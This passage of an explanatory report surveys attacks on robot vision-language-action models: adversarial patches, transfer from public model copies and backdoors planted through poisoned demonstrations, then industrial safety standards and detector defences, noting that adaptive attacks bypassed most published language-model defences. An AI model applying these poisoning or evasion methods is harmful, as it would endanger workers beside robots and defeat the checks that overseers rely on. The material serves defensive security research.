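Here *a* is the correct movement, *x* is a camera image, *x ⊕ p* is that image with the patch in it, and *â* is the movement the model outputs for the patched image. If the gripper should move 2 cm to the left and the patch makes it move 1 cm to the right, the error is 3 cm and the squared error is 9 cm². The attacker adjusts the colours of the patch to raise the average squared error over many images, so that one patch works throughout a task and often in other tasks.

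The search often produces a patch that resembles a robot, even though the formula doesn't specify what the patch should look like. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) found that one such patch produced strong robot-like features in OpenVLA's internal representation of the image where there was no robot. The model has to locate its arm before it can move it to the bottle, and with the patch in view it seems to detect two arms.

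They then added a second, ordinary-looking robot arm to the simulated scene. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 53–78%, depending on the group of tasks, to 1–7%. Another VLA model, π0, fell from at least 85% to 25–61%. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) found a smaller effect when a picture of an arm covered 5% of the image. The picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 16% to 66% in one group of tasks, but only from 24% to 29% in another. The size and position of the false arm probably matter. An attacker may still be able to confuse some of these models with a photograph and no mathematics, just as recorded readings were enough to fool several plant detectors.

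### Attacks in simulation

Most of this research uses LIBERO, a simulator benchmark with four groups of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Li and colleagues used it to test nine attacks on three open models. An attacker with full knowledge of OpenVLA could make it fail every task with either of two kinds of patch. The same kinds of patch made SpatialVLA fail 39% and 55% of the time. Only one of them could be used against π0-FAST, a variant of π0, and it made the model fail 25% of the time. Adding carefully chosen text to the instruction froze the arm in 79% of trials with OpenVLA, 7% with SpatialVLA and none with π0-FAST.

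π0-FAST looked fairly robust until researchers found a better attack. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an image generator to search for patches that look like ordinary pictures. Their attacker needs only query access. The patches made π0-FAST fail every task, compared with 21% failures with a harmless patch and about 15% with none. OpenVLA failed 86% of the time, compared with 40% with a harmless patch and 24% with none.

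Each patch took about 200,000 queries. On a robot that answered five queries a second, that would take more than 11 hours, and the attacker would need a way to feed it images. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the model can run the queries unobserved on their own computer, without the risk of setting off alarms that comes with querying a plant's detector.

### Practising on a public copy

A company that builds a robot on an open model usually trains it further on its own tasks. An attacker can download the original model but not the company's version, so an attack developed on the original must also work on the company's version. *VLA-Hijack* and *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the simulator by preparing patches on a version of OpenVLA and trying them on other models. The table gives average failure rates.

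| Target model | No patch | Patch prepared on OpenVLA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained for three other groups of tasks | 29% | nearly 100% | *VLA-Hijack* |
| UniVLA | 5% | 74% | *VLA-Hijack* |
| CronusVLA | 8% | 21% | *VLA-Hijack* |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four groups together | 2% | 94% | Lu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on each group separately | 3% | 57% | Lu and colleagues |
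| π0 | 8% | 14% | Lu and colleagues |

A patch of random noise raised the average failure rate by less than five percentage points for each of the first three models, so the *VLA-Hijack* results are not just the effect of an unfamiliar object. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with an improved training recipe, which makes it much more successful at its tasks but did not protect it from the attack.

Lu and colleagues explain transfer by assuming that a simple linear translation can roughly convert one model's internal features into another's. If a patch shifts the features of the attacker's copy by Δ*z*, it then shifts the target's features by an amount Δ*g* that satisfies

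$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert_2\;\ge\;\sigma\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert_2-\varepsilon$$

Here *σ* is the smallest factor by which the translation can scale a shift, and *ε* limits the part that the translation misses. With *σ* = 0.5 and *ε* = 2, a shift of 10 in the copy guarantees a shift of at least 3 in the target. With *σ* = 0.1, the same shift in the copy guarantees no shift in the target. In their measurements, one linear translation explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, so a patch could easily fail.

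The attack mostly did not work on π0, which has a different design and different training data. When Han and colleagues tried the same method against π0-FAST, the robot's failure rate was 26%, only five points higher than with a harmless patch. Attacks developed on a copy of a model therefore work very well against closely related models but unreliably against others. This puts companies that build on popular open models at risk. There seems to be no published test of whether such patches work on a closed commercial model like Google DeepMind's.

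Lighting, printing and camera angle make attacks harder in real scenes. Both Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues report results for a "physical" setting, but they ran these tests in the simulator. The tests were "physical" only in that the patches came from models trained on real-world recordings. Such patches made the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT fail 60% of the time, instead of 94%.

### Attacks on real arms

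In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the flat patch with a ball of 3 cm radius and worked out its surface pattern using only the models' outputs. In simulation, the ball lowered success rates by 31 to 40 percentage points. They then printed the ball and placed it near a real two-armed robot. The next table shows this experiment alongside the other physical tests that give failure rates.

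| Test | What the attacker knows | Failures without attack | Failures with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues, bottle into pot | Some of the model's internals | 28% | 88% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, toy tiger from bowl to bowl | Some of the model's internals | 42% | 92% |
| Yang and colleagues, RDT model, five tasks | Outputs only | 57% | 82% |
| Yang and colleagues, π0 model, five tasks | Outputs only | 40% | 72% |
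| Wang, Xu and Li, toy duck into bowl | A public version of the model | 5% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, π0-FAST model | Patch reused from simulation | not reported | 42.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, three tasks | A public model only | not reported | 9 of 9 trials |

None of these tests has a reported result for a harmless patch or a plain ball on the same arm. In the simulator, Han and colleagues' harmless patch added 16 points to OpenVLA's failure rate. An effect of that size would explain more than half of the harm the ball did to the RDT model, but only a small part of the 50 to 70 points in the bottle, tiger and duck tests.

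The 42.5% failure rate that Li and colleagues report with the patch is the weakest of these figures. In a separate test on the same arm, their models failed 40% of the time with no attack. Those models had been planted with hidden triggers, which may have made them worse at their normal work. But if an untouched model did no better, the patch would have had almost no effect.

Wang, Han and colleagues ran 50 trials for each task and condition. Their attacker sees only the beginning of a task and needs about 50 seconds on a data-centre chip to calculate a patch. The arm would be well into the task by then, but a factory robot repeats its work all day, so an attacker could film one cycle and put up the patch before a later one. Hiding the patch would be harder, because it was 18 cm square and stood on a rigid support facing the camera.

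A failure in these tests usually means only that the robot didn't finish its task, which is much less serious than hurting someone. Han and colleagues show more precise control of a real arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm froze when their patch came into view, carried on when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back. Another patch made the arm move forward when it shouldn't have. They give no success rates for these demonstrations. Whether a wrong movement injures anyone also depends on stops, speed limits and separation distances, which may work independently of the model.

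A robot's joint sensors can help expose some of these patches. Wang, Xu and Li used the sensor readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image, then compared this with where the model seemed to locate it. The check detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials. Making the model ignore suspicious parts of the image also let the arm finish its task in 16 of those trials, compared with 5 without the check. The check could still miss a patch that hides the bottle from the model without affecting where it locates the arm.

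### Triggers planted in training

Poisoning can give a robot model a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when it encounters a particular trigger. *BadVLA* (2025) put a backdoor in the robot model OpenVLA, with a small block of pixels in the image as the trigger. In simulated tasks, the model succeeded more than 95% of the time without the trigger and failed more than 95% of the time with it, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary tasks would find nothing wrong.

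Li and colleagues went further and made a robot carry out a different task, chosen by the attacker. They altered 4% of the demonstrations the model learned from, adding an object to the scene and a code word to the instruction, and replacing the correct movements with the attacker's. In simulation, the object and code word triggered the attacker's movements in 75% of trials with OpenVLA and about half of the trials with the other two models. On a real arm, with a blue cube as the object, the rate was 50%. In one version, the arm put a piece of fried chicken on a plate.

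*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that aims to take over whole movements by poisoning only 1% of the training data and optimising the trigger object's surface, position and size. If a factory collected 1,000 demonstrations, 1% would be ten. One employee or contractor who guides the robot by remote control, as Mercedes' staff did, could record that many.

Other backdoors are triggered by ordinary conditions instead of a strange object. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses a common feature of the scene, such as an open drawer or an upside-down cup, and *State Backdoor* (2026) uses a slight change to the robot's starting position. These triggers are hard to notice, but an everyday one could also activate the backdoor by accident. If the robot failed whenever someone left a drawer open, its engineers might work out why.

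*SilentDrift* (2026) describes a backdoor that exploits how many VLA models plan several movements at once. If a model plans eight movements from each picture and the backdoor adds 2 mm to each movement, the gripper is 16 mm off before the model processes another picture, which is enough to miss a small part. The backdoor activates only when the robot reaches a point in its task where it can no longer recover. The attacker needs to poison only a few frames of the training data, and the training curves look the same as those of a clean model.

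### Is hacking the robot easier?

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could then infect others nearby. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems. Earlier that year, the same researchers had described an undocumented remote-access service on an older Unitree robot dog.

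These are ordinary software flaws, and exploiting them takes no knowledge of machine learning. They also give an attacker much more power than an adversarial patch does. An attacker with full control of a robot can drive it, watch through its cameras and switch off functions that run in its software. A patch mostly makes the robot fail at its task, and it doesn't always work on real arms. Wang, Han and colleagues also cite exploitable weaknesses in the Robot Operating System, software that many kinds of robot use, so the problem isn't limited to Unitree.

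If the robot's software has a flaw that the attacker can reach, hacking the robot is clearly the easier route. An adversarial patch becomes attractive when the software is well protected or the robot is disconnected from any network. A visitor could leave a patch in view of the camera, or a supplier could print one on its boxes, without breaking into anything or leaving a trace in the logs. The patch may also keep working for longer than a software exploit. A manufacturer can often fix a software flaw with an update, but removing a model's weakness may require retraining, and the new version may have the same weakness. A backdoor takes the most preparation, because the attacker has to reach the training data or the model before the factory starts using the model.

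### When robots share a model, a map or a controller

If all ten robots in a warehouse run the same model, a printed box that confuses one can confuse them all, leaving none to take over the work as the others could after a single breakdown. The experiments on transfer suggest that giving each robot extra training for its own job would not change this much, because the patch in *VLA-Hijack* defeated OpenVLA models trained for different tasks almost every time. Using unrelated models would help more, but the operator would have to maintain several systems.

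Training one model on the whole fleet's recordings also spreads poisoned data. Ten bad demonstrations at one site can plant a trigger in robots at every other site. The attacker doesn't need to know where those robots are, especially if the trigger is something as common as an open drawer.

A robot that shares a map with others can be affected by something it never sees. Suppose a patch makes one robot misjudge its position by two metres, so it records a shelf in the middle of an aisle. The other robots will detour around a shelf that isn't there, which will slow deliveries. The opposite error, a map that shows a blocked aisle as clear, could be more dangerous, but each robot's own scanners should still detect the obstacle. Robots that trust the map more than their scanners would lose that protection.

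A fleet controller, the central software that assigns jobs and routes, is a more direct target. An intruder who takes it over can use valid commands to send every robot to the same aisle or stop them all, without misleading any learned model. An attack can also spread through a fleet without the controller. One that used the Unitree flaw could pass from robot to robot over Bluetooth.

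## What protects people beside a misled robot?

An adversarial patch that sends a robot arm the wrong way can injure someone only if the arm reaches them with enough speed or force. Safety functions, such as an emergency stop, are meant to prevent this. They are engineered separately from ordinary control and must work when it fails. They matter most for collaborative robots, which are industrial robots designed to work near people without a fence.

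The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. In 2016, a supplement called ISO/TS 15066 added rules for people and robots that share a workspace, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed most of them. The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) explains that collaboration is a property of the whole application, not just the robot. For example, a slow, light arm can still hurt someone if it is holding a blade.

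### Four ways to protect the operator

In *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) describe a spot-welding cell where an operator and a robot exchange parts through a shared hand-over area. ISO/TS 15066 offers four ways to protect the operator, and the cell uses all of them except hand guiding:

- **Monitored stop:** the robot stands still with its motors powered, and a safety function checks that it doesn't move. This applies when the robot and the operator need the hand-over area at the same time.
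- **Hand guiding:** the robot moves only when the operator pushes or pulls it.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops if they get too close. This applies when the operator walks into the cell.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure them. This applies when the robot brings a part to the hand-over area while the operator approaches.

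If the operator enters the cell, the welding machine has to switch off too, because stopping the arm doesn't prevent burns from sparks.

For force limiting, engineers work out how fast the arm may move when it hits someone. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a limit on the energy of the collision becomes a limit on speed:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}$$

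Here *F* is the largest force the body part may receive, *k* is its stiffness, and *m* is the effective mass of the robot (*r*) or the body part (*h*). Suppose the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness 25,000 newtons per metre and the body part's mass 40 kg. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may move at up to 0.34 metres per second. If the robot's effective mass is really 20 kg, the speed limit falls to 0.26 metres per second, so a robot set up for the lower mass would move about 30% too fast.

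A misled robot could injure someone even when its safety function is working. Engineers check the force limit for a particular tool and part. If a planted trigger makes the arm pick up a heavier or sharper object, the limit may no longer protect people.

### Why the learned model usually can't switch them off

Safety functions usually run on separate hardware. ISO allows them to be part of the robot, part of a protective device, or split between the two. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and a warning field around it. If the protective field ends at 1 metre and the warning field at 3 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person stands 2 metres away. It stops if the person steps into the protective field.

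Force limiting can use sensors in the robot's joints. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured collisions with an arm whose safety controller stopped it when the external load on any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres. Neither this check nor the laser scanner needs to recognise a person, so a patch that disrupts the robot's camera-based recognition doesn't affect them.

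The 2025 standard also sets how reliable these functions must be. Most robots need Performance Level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the lower Level b is enough for small, slow robots whose arms weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 newtons and move at most 250 millimetres per second. These levels describe how rarely a function fails because of faults, and indicate little about how it would withstand deliberate tampering.

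### How much distance is enough?

Speed and separation monitoring depends on the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* defines it as the minimum distance at which the robot can still stop before hitting the person. It is a sum:

$$S_p=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+S_s+C+Z$$

The person moves at speed *v_h* throughout the robot's reaction time *T_r* and stopping time *T_s*. The robot moves at speed *v_r* until it begins to brake, then travels a further distance *S_s* before stopping. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

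Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards them at 1.0. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The allowances total 0.2 metres. The last column shows the effect of the system detecting the person half a second late.

| Part of the distance | Normal detection | 0.5 seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 1.44 m |
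| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances for reach and measurement error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 2.39 m |

If the engineers set the distance to 1.09 metres and detection is half a second late, the robot hits the person before it starts to brake. The two approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so they meet after about 0.4 seconds, but the robot starts braking only after 0.6 seconds.

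The result also depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to walk. ISO/TS 15066 uses 1.6 metres per second when nobody measures the person's speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 because its workspace is small. In the example above, the lower speed would reduce the distance from 1.09 to 0.77 metres, which is too short for someone walking at normal speed.

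A fixed speed can also cause needless stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses measurements of the person's acceleration to predict how close they will get. However, an attacker may be able to falsify these measurements, which isn't possible with a fixed speed.

### When does fooling the person detector matter?

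A learned person detector can help a robot plan its path while a laser scanner monitors the protective field. If an attacker hides a person from the detector, the robot may move straight toward them, but the scanner still stops it. The attack endangers people directly only if the safety function relies on the learned detector.

Factories have a reason to use learned detectors to protect people, because the robot can work faster with them. Bricher and Müller had a robot tighten three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. The robot took 35.1 seconds when it always moved slowly enough for safe contact, and 27.0 seconds when a laser scanner let it speed up while nobody was near. With the best of four learned detectors, it took 22.8 seconds. A laser scanner can't distinguish a person from another object or a hand from a head, so a robot that relies on one has to move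 more cautiously.

But the learned detectors were slow. Their longest delays ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds, during which a person could walk 0.49 to 1.30 metres. Bricher and Müller add only 5 millimetres for the robot's own travel, although their robot could move at 1.6 metres per second. By the formula above, the robot could travel up to another 1.3 metres during the longest delay. A safe distance might therefore have to be much larger than theirs, which would reduce the time saved.

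The detectors also made mistakes without any attacker. They had trouble detecting partly hidden people, and one failed to detect a person at all in certain poses. An attacker might therefore not need a specially designed patch, since a stack of boxes in the right place could hide someone just as well.

In this system, the detector's result passed through a safety PLC, but if an attack had made the detector miss a person, the PLC would still have let the robot move at full speed. The limit for contact with a hand was 0.1 metres per second, and the robot could have struck someone's hand at up to 16 times that speed. The joint sensors could have stopped the robot only after the impact.

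Bricher and Müller say that their system is neither certified nor ready for use, and they tested it with one person on one task. They call for more work on certification, robustness, fail-safe behaviour and cross-checks between cameras. Their experiment therefore gives evidence of what a learned detector could save, but doesn't show that one can be certified for this role. A factory that buys such a system should check whether the certificate covers the detector or only the hardware around it.

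Even a detector outside the safety function can affect it indirectly. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, cameras record where people spend their time, and software uses these records to propose new safety settings for the cell. An attacker who stopped the cameras from detecting people in one area for weeks could make that area look empty, much as slow poisoning misleads a plant detector. Engineers can guard against this by checking each proposal against the true layout and the worst case, in which someone walks into an area that is usually empty.

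### Taking over the robot's controller

Like the Unitree flaw, some earlier flaws gave an attacker control of a robot. In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues described in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* how they took over the controller of a common factory arm through its network connection, without a valid password.

In one test, researchers changed a setting that controls how accurately a joint follows its planned path. The arm strayed by less than 2 millimetres, which could still ruin a precisely machined part. In another, they altered the operator's handheld display to show the motors off and the robot in manual mode when the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. An operator who trusted the display might have walked up to an arm that the attacker could start at any moment.

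The researchers also prepared settings meant to drive the joints beyond their physical limits. They didn't test these settings because doing so could have destroyed the arm, but a technician who normally operated the robot confirmed that they would be destructive.

The controller also had a separate safety board, made mostly of relays and circuits that users could not reprogram. The emergency stop was wired to this board, so an operator who noticed something wrong could still have stopped the arm, though perhaps too late to avoid a sudden movement. The arm worked inside a cage. A newer model from the same manufacturer, designed to work beside people, had no cage and switched between manual and automatic mode in software. The researchers didn't have that robot, so they could only infer from its code that an attacker might be able to switch modes remotely.

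The manufacturer fixed or mitigated all the reported flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how secure an updated controller is. But a follow-up by the same group, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, notes that factories can't quickly replace equipment designed for a network where every device was trusted. Security awareness was also low in 2017. Of the 20 robot users and researchers who answered a survey by Quarta and colleagues, about 30% had robots reachable from the internet, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment.

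### What the 2025 standard requires

The robot safety standards of 2017 did not explicitly consider attackers. The 2025 revision does, but ISO limits the cybersecurity requirements to what affects the safety of the robot. For example, the requirements would not cover theft of production data unless it also put someone at risk.

Hartmann and colleagues explain that robot manufacturers must now assess cyber threats. If a threat could create a safety risk, they must secure the robot's connections, authenticate its users and encrypt its communications. The companies that install the robot must do their own assessment and prevent unauthorised access to the controls. They must also tell the factory which protections, such as firewalls, they have installed and which updates it needs to make.

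Other new rules protect the safety functions more directly by requiring a checksum for safety settings. This is a short number calculated from the settings, used to check whether they have changed. A checksum detects accidental changes well, but an attacker who can rewrite both the settings and the checksum may go unnoticed. Quarta and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which an attacker can't forge without a secret key.

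The standard also requires protection against corrupted or delayed safety messages. If a person detector's message arrives half a second late, the robot can treat the delay as a fault and stop. This doesn't help if the message arrives on time but wrongly reports that nobody is there.

Most of these measures are meant to keep intruders out of the robot's computers and networks. They would have made the 2017 attacks harder, but they don't stop an adversarial patch. A threat assessment covers patches only if the person doing it thinks of them.

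### When security and safety conflict

Safety engineers test a particular version of a system and prefer to leave it unchanged, while security engineers want to change it whenever someone finds a flaw. Gleirscher and colleagues observe that security patches are common but that people rarely consider how these patches affect safety.

Whether a patch invalidates a safety certificate depends on what it changes. A correction to a report screen may not affect the safety functions. But if a patch encrypts the messages between a scanner and a robot, and this adds 0.05 seconds to the reaction time, the person and robot in the example get 13 centimetres closer before braking starts. The required distance rises from 1.09 to 1.22 metres. Unless someone enlarges the protective field, the patch makes the robot less safe even though it improves security.

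Checking a patch properly takes time, and the factory may have to stop the robot to install it. Quarta and colleagues quote an executive at the robot manufacturer FANUC, who said unplanned downtime can cost up to $20,000 a minute. Gleirscher and colleagues add that a supplier may deliver a patch only as a finished program, which makes it hard for the factory to see what has changed. Sometimes a flaw becomes public before any patch exists, and the factory has to choose between running a vulnerable robot and stopping production.

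Other security measures can also interfere with safety. Access rules might block data that a safety function needs, and detailed logging might slow a controller that has to react in milliseconds. Even stopping the robot as soon as someone suspects an intrusion isn't always safe, because the stopped arm may keep a worker pinned against a machine.

One way to handle these conflicts is to have the safety and security teams work separately but meet at agreed points to exchange findings and settle trade-offs. In the example above, the security team would report the extra 0.05 seconds before installing the patch, and the safety team would recalculate the distance. This takes little extra work if both teams know which changes affect reaction times, stopping or safety settings.

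Under IEC TR 63069, a technical report on industrial control systems, the security team establishes a protected perimeter and the safety team analyses the equipment inside it. This suits a laser scanner wired to a safety controller, because an attacker has to get through the perimeter to tamper with the connection. But an attacker can use an adversarial patch to fool a person detector based on machine learning from outside the perimeter, so the approach suits these detectors less well.

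## Which defences hold when the attacker knows them?

A plant that has recorded an attack can usually train its detector to catch the same attack next time, but an intruder who knows this will change the attack. The useful test is therefore an adaptive attack, which someone designs against a particular defence after studying how it works. NIST (2025) asks for such tests in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning because stronger attacks have often broken defences soon after they were published.

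Although real intruders often know little about the detector, it makes sense to assume a well-informed attacker. A plant can't tell how much an intruder knows, and a product that many plants buy won't stay secret for long.

### Why so many defences fail

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got round all thirteen defences they picked from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had already tried attacks they considered adaptive, but often they had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without tailoring it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried and used only well-known tools.

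A common flaw in defences is that they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose the tank's detector rounded its score to one decimal place. A tiny change in a reading would usually not change the score, so the gradient would be zero and would not show an attacker which way to change the reading. But the attacker could still try larger changes and see which ones raise the alarm. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference relied on hidden gradients, and that adaptive attacks got round all seven.

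The same thing can happen with industrial detectors. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest that sorts half-second windows of power-grid data into normal operation and five kinds of attack. The attacker could shift each physical input by up to a tenth of its usual spread. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the six classes.

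| Attack | Ordinary detector | Adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Gradients from a surrogate model | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Queries to the detector itself | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Queries, also changing network data | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The ordinary detector scored 0.96 without an attack. It would seem fairly robust from the first two rows alone, because attacks using gradients did no better than random changes. These attacks edit the detector's inputs directly, without checking that a real grid could produce them, so the last row is closer to a worst case than to a forecast of real attacks.

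Newer defences have the same problem. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) presents two detectors that look for altered gaps between network messages, because the attack in its tests alters only those gaps. The paper acknowledges that the tests assume an attacker who is unaware of the detectors. An attacker who knew about them could change something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences.

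Adaptive attacks can now be partly automated. An AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 broke 21% of real image-classifier defences without help, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate such attacks.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model with altered examples that carry the correct label. In its full form, the developer searches for the most damaging alterations, trains on them, and repeats the search against the improved model:

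$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *f* is the model, *θ* its parameters, *x* an input, *y* its correct label, and *L* a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker chooses the alteration *δ* from a permitted set *S*.

The choice of *S* affects both which attacks a detector catches and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose it raises an alarm when the reported tank level is below 0.60, and recorded attacks report 0.40. If *S* allows changes of up to 0.21, training adds examples at 0.61, labelled as attacks, and raises the alarm limit to 0.62. An attacker who raises the 0.40 reading by 0.23 still avoids the alarm. If the true level sometimes dips to 0.615, the new limit also causes false alarms. NIST lists adversarial training among the three kinds of defence that have held up best, but warns that it usually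 makes a model less accurate on unaltered data and takes a lot of computation.

Two papers report gains from this kind of training on industrial data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) used recordings from a small power-system testbed. They used a neural network to alter attack records, then tested a random forest and a decision tree on them. The forest's F1 score was 0.57 at the worst setting. They then added a fifth of the most damaging altered records to the training data. On altered records, the retrained forest scored 0.76 and the retrained tree 0.80, which they report as gains of 2 and 11 percentage points.

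The retrained models faced more records from the attack method they had just learned to recognise, and nobody mounted a new attack against them. The detectors were also poor to begin with. The random forest had raised false alarms on 6,149 of the 8,989 normal test records, and a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored about 0.59.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report an accuracy of 95% on SWaT. They altered recorded attacks to make 112,480 training samples, added normal data, and tested the trained detectors on the original attack recording. Their random forest reached 88% accuracy even though it never raised an alarm and so missed all 53,900 attack records. The best detector caught 34,060 of them, or 63%, with no false alarms.

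That is a respectable result for detecting ordinary attacks, though the researchers trained the detector on altered copies of the same attacks they used to test it. It isn't evidence that the detector resists evasion, because none of the test attacks had been altered to fool it.

So neither gain came from a test against an adaptive attacker. The benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues comes closer to such a test because its query attack, CorrShift, targets the retrained detector itself. Under this attack, adversarial training raised the decision tree's accuracy from 0.2% to 26.3% but lowered that of naive Bayes from 50.2% to 0%.

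Adversarial training seems to have helped the tree a little and badly hurt the naive Bayes detector. The second result is suspicious because the two naive Bayes detectors had identical published accuracy, precision and recall before the attack, so the training may hardly have changed the model. The gap between 50.2% and 0% could then come from the attack runs. All four detectors were also weak before the attack. The benchmark therefore doesn't prove that adversarial training fails in general, but it does show that a detector labelled "adversarially trained" can still fail completely.

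Hoque and colleagues provide the best evidence that the method helps. They also attacked a detector on a simulated grid with 14 connection points, recalculating all the readings so that they obeyed the grid's equations. The attack cut the share of false readings that the detector caught to 26%. Training on such physically possible attacks, including ones that had already fooled the detector, raised this share to 53%, but the F1 score without an attack fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

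### Noise and filters

Randomised smoothing, another defence on NIST's list, runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. Suppose the tank's detector correctly raises an alarm for levels from 0.40 to 0.60, except that a quirk in its training makes it accept those between 0.52 and 0.53. An attacker who finds this gap can report 0.525. If the detector adds random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, only about a tenth of the copies fall in the gap, and the rest vote for an alarm.

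For some inputs, smoothing can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the verdict. The proof doesn't cover larger changes. The added noise also makes it harder to tell normal inputs from abnormal ones. When Hoque and colleagues applied smoothing to their grid detector, its score under the query attack rose from 0.67 to 0.80, but it raised false alarms on 9.1% of normal windows, or about one every five and a half seconds at two windows a second.

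A filter, by contrast, removes variation from the readings before the model receives them. One detector in the benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues smoothed each signal over 101 readings. It still caught nearly all the attack data, but its false alarms rose sharply. A simple average over 101 readings would shrink a false shift lasting 60 readings to about 59% of its size. But an attacker who knows the filter's length can hold the shift for more than 101 readings, so that it passes through at full size. The filter also does little to reduce a slow drift.

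Filtering also delays detection. An average over the last 101 seconds describes the plant as it was about 50 seconds ago. That delay may not matter for a large tank, but it would use up a good part of the time available in the testbed where false readings pushed water to a damaging pH in under three minutes.

### Checks against physical laws

A physical check compares readings with each other by using equations the plant must obey. Suppose a pipe carrying 10 litres a second splits into two branches carrying 6 and 4. A meter on each pipe gives three readings, but only two of the flows can vary freely, because the first is always the sum of the others:

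$$\begin{pmatrix}10\\6\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}6\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

If an attacker changes the 6 to an 8, the check finds 2 litres too many. If the attacker also changes the 10 to a 12, the numbers add up again.

Grid operators use the same kind of check on a larger scale, writing the readings as *z* = *Hx* + *e*. The matrix *H* describes the network, *x* is its true state, and *e* is measurement noise. An attacker who knows *H* can pick any false change of state *c* and add *Hc* to the readings:

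$$z+Hc=H(x+c)+e$$

The altered readings fit a grid in state *x* + *c* exactly as well as the true readings fit one in state *x*. The residual stays the same, so no threshold on it can detect the alteration.

Hoque and colleagues tested a detector using this residual on a simulated grid. It caught 99% of crude false values but only 7% of consistent ones. Its false-alarm rate was 6%, so it detected consistent false values little better than chance. Attackers who knew part of the network were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that didn't fit together.

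This defence is still useful because it forces the attacker to obtain an accurate, up-to-date model of the network and to control enough meters to keep the false readings consistent. For many intruders, that is harder than fooling a neural network. But the defender also needs an accurate model and has to update it whenever the plant changes.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from an adaptive test in a water plant. Several sites train a detector together, and three of them send poisoned data. A gate rejects data that break known physical relations, so the attackers adjust their data to satisfy these relations. Even when the gate excluded none of the attackers, this constraint reduced the damage by 19% to 40%. The damage fell by 75% to 86% when the gate excluded one attacker, and by 100% when it excluded all three. The gate can only enforce relations between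 quantities that the plant measures, so an attack that breaks none of these relations gets through.

### Detectors that treat time differently

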